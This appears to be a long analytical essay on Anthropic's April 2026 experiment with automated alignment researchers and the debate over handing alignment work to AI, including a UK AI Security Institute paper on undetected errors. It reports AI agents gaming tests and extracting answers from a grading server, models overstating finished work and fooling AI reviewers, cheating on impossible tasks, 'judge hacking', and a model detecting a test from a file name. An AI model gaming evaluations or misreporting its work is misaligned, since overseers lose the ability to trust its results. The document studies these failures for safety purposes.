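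So the method can fail in two ways. Confident but inaccurate opinions make good labels worse, as in the coding example. Weak opinions change so few labels that the student trains on almost the same data as it would have without them. A gain of 0.5 points is about what one would expect from that.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was how they drew out what the model knew, rather than a fundamental limit of the method. They mention two alternatives that they did not try. One is to have the model reason in writing about the two replies before it chooses. The other, "continuation logprobs", uses the probability the model gives to a longer stretch of text, such as an entire reply, instead of a single letter. This might suit a pretrained model better, since it has learned to predict how a text continues. But a reply's probability falls with each added word, so the experimenter would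 have to correct for length.

### Which method did Anthropic test?

In its announcement, Anthropic says it tried the agents' "most effective method" on Sonnet 4, but in the technical account, Wen and colleagues call it "one of AARs' top-performing ideas". They identify it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 on chat. At least two methods had done better, including the one that scored 0.97 and the consistency method, which scored 0.93.

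The technical account is probably correct, because the people who ran the trial wrote it and it points to a specific method. Both versions could be true if the 0.97 method were a refined form of EM posterior, but that seems unlikely. EM posterior starts from the student's zero-shot predictions, and Wen and colleagues blame this kind of reliance for the second method's failure on coding, where the 0.97 method did well.

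The second method may have been EM posterior. Neither account names it in the text, and the chart captions identify the two methods only as red and blue. Of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, EM posterior best fits their explanation of the coding failure, because the other four depend mainly on the teacher's labels, the student's activations or what happens during training.

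However, Anthropic says the two methods it moved to math and coding were the two highest-performing on chat, and EM posterior's 0.78 was not the second-highest score. The announcement may have been imprecise here too, since Wen and colleagues call the methods only "two representative ideas". Alternatively, the second method could be one that neither account describes.

If the method was EM posterior, the coding failure and the Sonnet 4 result have much the same cause. In both cases, the method depended on an untrained student model's predictions, and those predictions weren't useful.

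Wen and colleagues don't explain why they chose EM posterior for Sonnet 4, but practical considerations may have played a part. They note that a company also has to consider whether a method uses its hardware efficiently and fits its existing systems. EM posterior mostly changes the training labels, and it produces a single model that runs like any other. The method that scored 0.93 trains 16 students and averages their answers, which takes little compute with a four-billion-parameter model but would take a lot with a commercial one.

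The discrepancy matters because coverage repeated the announcement's version. The Decoder reported that the "winning method" had brought no significant improvement in production and wrote in its headline that the results had "vanished". It also gave the 0.5-point figure, which is not in the announcement but appears in the technical account right after the description of EM posterior. Clark likewise wrote that the researchers had applied the most effective method to Sonnet 4.

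More accurately, a method with a PGR of 0.78 on small models gave no measurable gain in one early trial on Sonnet 4. By Wen and colleagues' account, Anthropic has reported no trial on that model of the winning method, which had a PGR of 0.97. This removes the main evidence that the winning method fails in production, but there is still no evidence that it works there.

### Three explanations for the missing gain

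Some independent evidence supports poor elicitation, the explanation that Wen and colleagues favour. In the 2025 paper on unsupervised elicitation, Llama 3 models often did no better than guessing with a zero-shot prompt, but did well on chat preferences after training on labels they had generated themselves. The way researchers question a pretrained model can therefore greatly affect its apparent knowledge. It would be surprising if a model as capable as the one behind Sonnet 4 had no useful knowledge of which of two replies is more helpful.

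Weak preferences don't prove poor elicitation, because even a well-elicited model should give probabilities near 0.5 when two replies to the same request are almost equally good.

Another possibility is that the agents overfitted their methods to the Qwen models and the chat data. Anthropic draws the lesson from the trial that agents tend to exploit opportunities "unique to the models and datasets they're given". The agents kept EM posterior because it scored well with Qwen3-4B-Base. If that model answers A-or-B questions unusually decisively, perhaps because its pretraining data included many multiple-choice questions, the agents would have had no reason to notice that their method depended on that decisiveness.

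Overfitting and poor elicitation overlap here. A method that works only when a simple question gets a clear answer is in a sense overfitted, but a better question might be enough to fix it.

The difference in size is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may not carry over to large ones, and may do worse than ideas that agents would find by working on large models directly. But their example of a size-dependent idea relies on a strong model's zero-shot ability, and so might fail on a *small* model. EM posterior also relies on that ability, so it should benefit from a more capable student. The cause was probably something about the production data or the A-or-B question.

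The remaining explanation is that there was less to gain. The Qwen teacher had only half a billion parameters and presumably made many mistakes, so correcting its labels could help a lot. If the labels in the production test came from people or a capable model, they may have contained far fewer errors, and those errors would be harder to correct, because a student has to be more than 90% confident to overrule a teacher that is 90% accurate. If the model trained on uncorrected labels already scored within a point of the best it could reach, even a perfect method could have added at most one point.

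Neither account includes the figures needed to rule this out. Poor elicitation is the best supported of the three explanations, because the team observed the weak preferences directly and they are enough to explain the result. However, a small gap could have hidden any gain even if the preferences had been strong.

### An experiment to separate them

The team could first measure the room for improvement by finetuning the model behind Sonnet 4 on the uncorrected labels and on ground-truth labels, with several random seeds for each, and comparing the averages. If the difference is no larger than the noise, the trial could not have shown a gain, so its result is not evidence for or against the method.

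If there is a real gap, the next step is to check how often the student's preferences are right, as well as how strong they are. The preference of 0.52 in the earlier example could come from a student that picks the better reply 75% of the time but has only weak preferences. Scaling up the preferences to match the student's accuracy might then be enough to make the method work. If the A-or-B answers are close to chance but the model does well when it reasons first, the problem is poor elicitation. If every way of asking gives answers near chance, the model may lack the knowledge, or the replies may be too similar to tell apart.

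The team could also replace the student's opinions with artificial ones of known accuracy, say 75%, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. If Sonnet 4 then improves, the other steps work at that scale and the problem was only in the student's opinions.

The trial changed the model and the data at once, so the team would have to change them separately to test for overfitting. It could run the method with the two Qwen models on the production data, and with Sonnet 4 on the original chat data, using labels from the original Qwen teacher. Success with Qwen on the production data would suggest that the method depends on the student model. Success with Sonnet 4 on the original data would suggest that it depends on the dataset, or on the better labels that may have come with it.

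The Qwen half of this would take little compute because the models are small. Only Anthropic can finetune Sonnet 4, but outside researchers could take a similar step with the larger downloadable Qwen models, using the published code and datasets. Including the 0.97 method in all these runs would also settle whether it transfers, but Anthropic would first have to disclose what the method is.

### Why out-of-distribution tests gave no warning

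Every chat score the agents received already included out-of-distribution examples, from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Researchers normally use such examples to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and so fails on photographs of cows on a beach.

Out-of-distribution tests had already missed the agents' shortcuts on math and coding, because the shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution problems. A good out-of-distribution score was also weaker evidence than usual for two more general reasons.

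One problem is that the agents could see the score and use it to choose their methods. An agent that compares dozens of methods by a score that includes RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 will tend to keep the methods that suit those two benchmarks. An image classifier's developers would have the same problem if they chose among a hundred versions by testing each one on the beach photographs.

The other reason is that the tests used new examples with the same models. The student was always Qwen3-4B-Base, so a method that relied on a quirk of that model could do well on every test set and fail only when someone replaced the student, as happened with Sonnet 4.

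Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several domains and datasets at once. This would probably have exposed the second method's weakness early, because an agent that saw its score on coding would have had to fix or drop the method. But more datasets help only if they are hard to game, and only one of the team's three datasets, chat preference, was. The agents would also need several models, because more datasets would not have revealed that a method depended on one student.

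In August, Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise several safety benchmarks at once. They report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that the improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. They also let an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly, which avoids the transfer from a small model to a production model, the step that failed in April.

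## The case for handing measurable alignment problems to AI, April 2026

Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research on outcome-gradable problems is "already practical", even though the agents had gamed the test and one of their methods had given no measurable gain on Sonnet 4. They argue that alignment has more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so having agents raise scores on well-defined problems would free people for vaguer and riskier work that needs human judgement.

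Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. It wrote that the result was "certainly not a sign" that frontier models were now general-purpose alignment scientists, and it called human oversight essential. This is a case for delegating part of the work to AI, a much more modest proposal than leaving alignment to it. Two weeks earlier, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak had rejected the idea that current models are aligned well enough to "take it from here", pointing out that dishonesty and reward hacking remained unsolved.

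### How much of alignment research has a number

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work mainly by whether a metric improved. In normal science, like biology or physics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can settle many disagreements with further experiments and mathematical checks. In conceptual research, like philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith doesn't
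 class Einstein's relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because scientists could test it with mathematics and observation.

Research gets harder to evaluate as it moves from metrics to experiments to pure argument, and Carlsmith expects this to make it harder to automate too. Alignment research includes all three. He mentions weak-to-strong generalisation as an area where researchers have a number to raise, but he also lists the 2023 OpenAI study of it as an example of empirical science. Both descriptions seem right. In the 2023 study, Burns and colleagues had to invent a test and interpret its results, while the April agents only had to raise the score on an existing test. Safety cases, which argue that a particular system is safe enough to use, rely partly on conceptual argument.

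A lot of alignment work may still be measurable. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that PGR also measures progress on unsupervised elicitation and scalable oversight. To measure the alignment of production models, an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and a second model scores the conversation. Leike called this very imperfect, but the best alignment metric so far. AI control tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, and automated attackers can test its safeguards.

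*takes on automating alignment* (2026), a LessWrong forum post from 20 April, urges researchers to turn more of their problems into this form. For example, an agent could improve a filter for training data, scored by how much misalignment the filter prevents per example removed. Or a model could write large numbers of training environments to find out whether any cause emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more generally. The post estimates that a billion tokens of this work would cost about as much as a few hours of a person's time and would give much stronger evidence "in either direction".

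That seems too optimistic about one of the directions. If the model finds a harmful environment, other researchers can train on it and confirm the effect, but if it finds none, there may be none or the search may have been poor. Alignment researchers often want to show that a model will not do something, so these agents will probably help more with finding problems than with ruling them out.

The post also suggests that people could have beaten the April agents if they had run as many experiments. Even if this is true, it hardly weakens the case for delegation, because the agents' main advantage is that they can run more experiments than people can.

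Adding more agents can speed up research only so far. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But if 1,000 agents had shared the 800 hours of the April run, each would have had 48 minutes, and a single finetuning run could take nearly two hours. Many of the agents' experiments also built on the results of earlier ones, so even a larger team would have had to wait for those to finish.

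The same approach should also speed up research on making AI more capable, which has more metrics to improve. In Carlsmith's scariest scenarios, AI greatly accelerates capabilities research while safety work is still limited by slow and scarce human labor. That is a strong reason to delegate whatever alignment work can be delegated. Even then, alignment could fall further behind if the work without a metric takes as long as it does now.

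### Evaluation as the new bottleneck

If agents can propose and test ideas cheaply, Wen and colleagues expect evaluation to become the bottleneck in research. Someone has to find metrics, datasets and models on which agents can keep improving without overfitting or cheating.

Their own experiment is good evidence for this, since the agents found shortcuts in two of the three datasets despite the team's efforts to prevent them. Anthropic concluded that any use of automated researchers will need evaluations the agents can't tamper with, as well as people to inspect the results and methods.

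In January, Leike wrote that decisions based on taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would be a large gain even if people kept making those decisions. In the April experiment, though, people also had to spend time building the datasets and looking for cheating, and more agents would add to that work. But the team reported that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

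A month before Anthropic's announcement, David Demitri Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that execution was no longer the main bottleneck. In his view, the hard part is turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. AI can help brainstorm formalisations, but people have to judge whether these capture the right concern, and he thought this unlikely to change within 18 months.

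PGR illustrates his point. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model might find human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. An agent could raise PGR to 1 on the Qwen models without providing any evidence on this, because the test doesn't include a human supervisor. Nobody can learn from a score that it measures the wrong thing, but a person who has noticed the problem can design a second test for agents to work on.

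### Can many cheap experiments replace taste?

A common objection to automated research is that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work and which questions are worth asking. Anthropic answers that models may not need it, because agents that can run many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to what a researcher with excellent taste would have found. Wen and colleagues add that if taste means only picking directions that succeed, a diverse set of ideas may work just as well.

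When experiments are cheap, an agent can make up for a low success rate by testing more ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert's ideas work 30% of the time and an agent's only 3%. Twelve independent ideas from the agent have about a 31% chance of including one that works. If the April agents completed 400 training runs for their $18,000, each run cost $45 on average, so twelve would cost $540. The same approach may not be affordable on a production model, where a single experiment can cost far more.

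The argument also depends on being able to recognise a good idea after trying it. Suppose the test passes every idea that works and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas from the agent, 30 work and pass, and about 49 others also pass, so more than 60% of the apparent successes are false. With the expert's ideas, the figure would be about 10%. An agent with worse taste therefore needs a better test, so the effort saved on ideas has to go into evaluation.

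Leike suggested letting models try lots of things, filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would remove results that were only luck, but not a shortcut that works every time, such as choosing the most common answer to each maths problem. A commenter on his essay added that closely related models may share subtle errors of judgement, so a second opinion from another copy is worth less than one from an independent research group.

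Diversity isn't automatic either. The undirected agents in April soon settled on a few families of methods, and variants of one method, such as self-training, are not independent ideas.

By October 2026, the premise that models lack taste had become doubtful for some kinds of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who needs half as much as an expert has twice the taste. In these terms, Anthropic's argument is that a researcher with half an expert's taste can make up for it with twice the computing time. The extra time has to be on the same hardware, because more hardware allows more experiments at once but no extra rounds of learning from the results.

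The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate Claude agent wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The problems included modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, which are both close to alignment work. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they told the models which problem to solve.

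In April, people had also chosen the problem and had given each agent in the best run its starting direction. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has a stake in how people see its research, emphasized this in his newsletter on 20 April. He called the result a "very early" sign that AI could automate AI research, and wrote that systems can now do such research end to end after a little calibration by human experts. For him, the open question was when machines could propose good directions themselves. He thought this might lead beyond a machine economy to "an entire machine civilization".

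*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments that might lead to a larger study. The models ranked their proposals, and other agents then attempted all 415, regardless of rank. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

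The models were worse at choosing experiments than at proposing them. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. The models also had similar ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of the same argument, whether each worked alone or as a team. The auditors were language models, two of which were also among the models tested, so human experts might have valued the proposals differently.

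Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The assessment found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Africa believes that good taste becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. This is compatible with Anthropic's view, which sounds like the opposite, if the two refer to different decisions. When a reliable score exists, an agent can make up for choosing experiments poorly by running more of them, and the best models may now choose experiments better than experts do. Deciding which problem deserves the effort still takes taste, because no score measures that.

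### From crisp problems to fuzzy ones

Anthropic's most ambitious argument is that success on this particular crisp problem could help with fuzzy ones. It says this is why it chose weak-to-strong supervision for the study. Spelled out, the plan is roughly as follows:

1. Agents find much better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, using tasks with known answers to measure their progress.
2. The methods also work in other domains, including ones where nobody has reliable answers.
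3. People, or a weaker model, label examples of a fuzzy task as well as they can, and the new methods train a strong model on those flawed labels. Anthropic's example of such a task is scoping a research project.
4. The strong model can now judge that kind of work better than its supervisors, so its verdicts serve as the score for agents doing fuzzy research.

If all of this worked, agents could improve their research judgement much as they improved PGR. Wen and colleagues write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would "unlock bootstrapping" on problems without a gradable outcome.

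The April result supports the first step, though only for small models. The second step is the weakest, because nobody can calculate PGR without ground-truth labels. On coding, the team could see that one of the agents' methods had made the student worse than its teacher. If the same method failed on judging research projects, the trained model would still produce confident verdicts, and the team would have no score to reveal the failure. The transfers the team could measure give little reason to assume success, since even the best method's PGR halved between chat and coding.

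The agents did best on chat preference, which is already a fairly fuzzy task, and this supports Anthropic's case. But the ground truth for the training and in-distribution examples was human annotators' opinion, so a high PGR there partly measures agreement with people. That isn't enough for the fuzzy tasks that matter most in alignment, where human judgement may be systematically wrong.

Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. It guessed that the tasks it had labels for may not benefit from reasoning, which would explain why techniques that rely on reasoning gave no improvement. If that is right, the fuzzy tasks that researchers can measure may be a poor guide to the ones they can't.

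Carlsmith proposes several ways to test supervision methods in areas where answers are scarce. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and check whether people who had missed the mistakes can find them with AI help. Agents could run many experiments like these and invent others. None would prove that a method works where there are no answers, but success in several areas would make the second step much more credible.

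His route from empirical to conceptual research also depends less on one method. He hopes automated researchers will improve many ways of checking AI work at once, including debate between models, interpretability and studies of how behaviour generalises from easy tasks to hard ones, so the others may still help if weak-to-strong training disappoints. But he assumes agents that can do empirical science as well as top human experts, and the April experiment tested something easier. When Kirgis and colleagues gave later agents open research questions without a score, the questions' original authors rejected both resulting papers.

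The problem with the fourth step is that agents would be optimising against a judge that makes mistakes. In April they extracted information even from a server that held the correct answers. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Ryan Greenblatt described a related problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The essay isn't a reply to the study, but he based it mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic had used. On large, hard-to-check tasks, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. Separate AI reviewers helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced them of false achievements, occasionally even when he had told a reviewer to look for that exact type of cheating.

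Greenblatt acknowledged that he uses models in ways that make such behaviour more common. He thought there was about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree. Those are the tasks for which Anthropic's plan needs a trustworthy judge. In May, Bowkis and colleagues made a broader objection based on undetected errors of this kind.

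### Alien science and training for legibility

Even where a score is reliable, people may stop understanding the research, which Anthropic calls "alien science". Part of the appeal of agents is that they can find ideas people would not have considered, but over time these ideas could become very hard to verify or contain flaws that people struggle to catch. Wen and colleagues expect this to happen eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and they think science would then become mere hill-climbing instead of a way to understand things.

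In April the team could still understand all the agents' methods. When EM posterior failed on Sonnet 4, this helped the researchers trace the failure to the model's weak preferences. If they hadn't understood the method, they would have learned only that the score had not improved.

This matters more for alignment than for many other uses of AI. A company can use a chip design that nobody fully understands if the chip passes its tests. People who train a model more capable than themselves may not have a test that covers the cases they worry about, and will have to rely partly on knowing why the training method should work.

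Wen and colleagues suggest "legibility training" as a remedy but don't describe it. Presumably, developers would reward agents both for high scores and for methods and explanations that people can follow. This might rule out some methods that work well but are hard to explain, so developers would have to decide how much performance to give up.

A lot would depend on what earns the reward. If it is a reader's approval, agents may learn to write explanations that are merely convincing. Greenblatt found that runs which cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to reviewers. It might be safer to reward explanations that let a reader predict something testable, such as which datasets the method will fail on. For EM posterior, a good explanation would have let a reader predict the trouble on Sonnet 4 from the weakness of the model's preferences. But developers need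 this reward least on measurable problems, and it would work best there because they can only give it when they can run the test.

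## The UK AI Security Institute's objection, May 2026

In hoping to move from crisp problems to fuzzy ones, Anthropic assumes that somebody will notice when an AI judge of research is wrong. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody may notice. They describe how a company could hand its alignment research to AI agents, check the results carefully, conclude that its next model is safe, and be catastrophically wrong, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work.

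The institute cites the April experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents raise a score while people choose the targets and interpret the results. It worries more about a later stage, in which agents also invent the metrics. Human researchers came up with PGR. If an agent came up with the next such measure and it had a subtle flaw, the flaw would affect every study that used it.

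### What the research has to deliver

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so an agent that sometimes games a test is not necessarily scheming.

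The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 models rated 99% likely to be safe are safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. A mistake at one step can therefore affect all the later ones.

This plan could also fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because people and agents find no way to align the next model. In the second case, people would at least know the plan had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on research that looks convincing but contains undetected errors.

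### How an error gets through

A company cannot safely test a very capable model by giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's activations, and experiments on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave). Deciding how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the model in real use is a fuzzy task.

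Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, so that a reviewer may approve a wrong answer. In one of their examples from the history of science, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea.

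Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment research may not get that chance, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for the institute's alignment team, notes that in capabilities research a company can instead try an idea and see whether benchmark scores or profits rise. Griffin compares testing alignment ideas to testing a drug either on a patient, who may die, or in a petri dish, which is safe but may reveal little about the drug's effect on people.

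Agents also have to make fuzzy judgements long before the final assessment. An agent that searches a model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario and how to interpret the transcript. Each choice affects whether the experiment is valid, though the task may look like ordinary engineering.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could catch every false claim, so these figures don't show that reviewers miss such errors. Bowkis and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, which comes closer to showing this because the misleading write-ups it describes sometimes fooled AI reviewers.

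### Five reasons AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make undetected errors. Their case against automation therefore depends on AI being worse in this respect, and they give five reasons to expect that.

Optimisation pressure is probably the most important. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards work that looks right to a reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch of AI-written papers contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, missing ten in total. If training eliminates the obvious errors, reviewers find one error and miss nine. Almost as many errors get through as before, but the papers look far more reliable.

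AI agents may also make alien mistakes, ones that a human colleague would not make and a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and behave well. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so the model could detect a test from its text even if the file had a harmless name.

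Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes throughout the body of research. They can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes it harder to trace how one result depends on another. Finally, aligning a superintelligent model may require arguments that people cannot follow at all, and people could not find the errors in those arguments however much time they had.

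Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Developers train models on human approval, and copies of a model share its weights. The concern about arguments beyond human understanding is still speculative, and Wen and colleagues could follow all the methods their agents proposed in April. Alien mistakes could make review easier in some cases, because a human reader may more easily notice an error that no person would make. People and AI checking each other's work would then catch more errors than either would alone.

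Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research, and they don't estimate how likely this is. A company without automated researchers might still deploy its next model, relying on a much smaller amount of research done by humans.

### Three studies that share a flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose three studies test whether a model is safe, and each wrongly clears an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three clear an unsafe model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all their errors come from one shared flaw, the three studies are wrong about the same models, and the chance is 10%.

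To see what this does to the final assessment, suppose also that the model had a 20% chance of being unsafe before the studies, and that the studies always clear a safe model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unsafe after all three have cleared it is:

- with independent errors, (0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.025%
- with one shared flaw, (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

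A company that wrongly assumed the studies' errors were independent would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold. The flaw matters even if it causes only some of the errors. If it makes all three studies wrong at once 5% of the time and their other errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is still about 5%. Adding more studies with the same flaw would not bring it below that.

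Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as the use of the same interpretability technique. Others are much harder to spot, because the agents share training data, the human reviewers share biases and the whole field shares methods.

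Comparing the studies two at a time isn't enough either. Three studies could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and still all be wrong together in a quarter of cases instead of the eighth that full independence would give. This happens if the third study is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong.

Correlations can also change suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become wrong at the same time. A commenter on the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on LessWrong compared this to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to default together, and the estimates were badly wrong once prices stopped rising.

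Basing the assessment on a few especially informative studies could avoid the problem. But if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgement about which studies matter most.

### Why neither remedy is ready

Training agents on more human feedback would not help with tasks where human approval is a poor guide to correctness. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

One approach is generalisation, which means training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure something other than honesty, the agent may become good at predicting their results without learning to design a better test. The developer can't easily find out,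 because that would require judging the new designs.

Bowkis and colleagues think that models' existing success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence that skills carry over in the way the plan needs, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers could therefore train models on it directly. To trust generalisation on harder tasks, researchers would need either a theory that predicts when it works or a better way to check the results.

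The other remedy, scalable oversight, is meant to provide those checks by dividing a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue about an answer, and a human judge may only have to settle the one point that decides the argument. But the smaller questions can still be fuzzy. For example, someone might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to a very different model. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but researchers don't know how often that is true in alignment.

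The answers also have to be combined into an overall answer. Debate reduces a claim to a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may depend on one another, as in the example of the three studies, and no existing method does this well.

Pfau's later debate experiments had mixed results. Training models on debate games made their proposed answers more accurate, but also led to "judge hacking". In a follow-up to another debate experiment, he found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, whereas selecting the strongest critique made little difference except in one coding setting. Averaging reduces random noise but would not remove a mistake that all the critiques share.

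### Pfau's exchange with Leike

Pfau had made part of this argument before the paper came out, in his comment on correlated errors under Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*. In his view, people can trust science even though individual scientists often judge badly, because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. He argued that this protection would disappear if one model or a few closely related ones did most of the research.

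He also argued that there are too many fuzzy judgements to check. An agent writing code for an experiment makes many of them, such as what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. He expected these judgements to become less reliable as models move beyond the work that people have done and written about.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. But he expected a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thought people could use what they found to prompt the models to avoid these errors. He thought most of the small judgement calls didn't matter much. He added that for a human-level AI researcher, developers could collect training data directly from alignment researchers, so the model would not have to generalise far beyond human ability.

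Pfau answered that he was more worried about models becoming too good in ways nobody could understand. An agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week might develop good instincts about what to try next without being able to explain them. People would then have to follow its instincts or give up much of the speed they had gained.

Leike's answer is convincing for errors that people can find, and for the period he describes. It doesn't help with an error that reviewers share with the models, because nobody would know to prompt around it. The April experiment also suggests that finding errors may not be enough, since the agents found new ways to game the test after the team patched the old ones.

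### Would people simply trust AI research less?

Another commenter on the LessWrong summary thought that Bowkis and colleagues had overestimated the danger of false confidence. The commenter argued that people already know AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, so they will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and the main harm, in the commenter's view, would be lost productivity.

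Replying to this comment, one of the researchers behind the paper agreed that the difficulty of knowing how much to trust AI research was probably a core issue. They had been building an interface that shows the assumptions and datasets that different projects share and lets a person rerun a result with one click. They had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

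General distrust would have to be extreme to make up for a shared flaw. In the example of the three studies, a cautious reader who doubled each error rate from 10% to 20% but still assumed independence would calculate a joint error of 0.8%, far below the true 10%. To reach 10%, the reader would have to assume that each study misses 46% of unsafe models. Anyone that sceptical would also learn very little from good, independent studies, which is the loss of productivity the commenter predicted.

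A third commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than it sounds. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for missing ones. This replaces one vague judgement with many specific checks. The commenter acknowledged that this method doesn't help with combining correlated evidence or deciding whether a proxy is related to alignment.

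### Do benchmarks avoid the problem?

In August, Chen and colleagues argued that their kind of automated research was comparatively safe. They had agents reduce specific failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. They wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works.

This is a good answer to whether a score went up, but it doesn't settle whether the model is now safer in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for safety in use. They also warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The title of another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, limits the claim in the same way.

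Automated work on measurable problems could also help to solve the harder ones, as Carlsmith hopes. Several of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose would suit this approach, because the researchers running them would know the right answers:

- Non-experts use an oversight method to judge work in a field they don't know, and experts in that field check their verdicts.
- Agents continue research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the actual results are available for comparison.
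- One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

Agents could run many variations of these tests and improve the oversight methods that do best. People would still have to judge whether success on such tests carries over to questions with no known answer.

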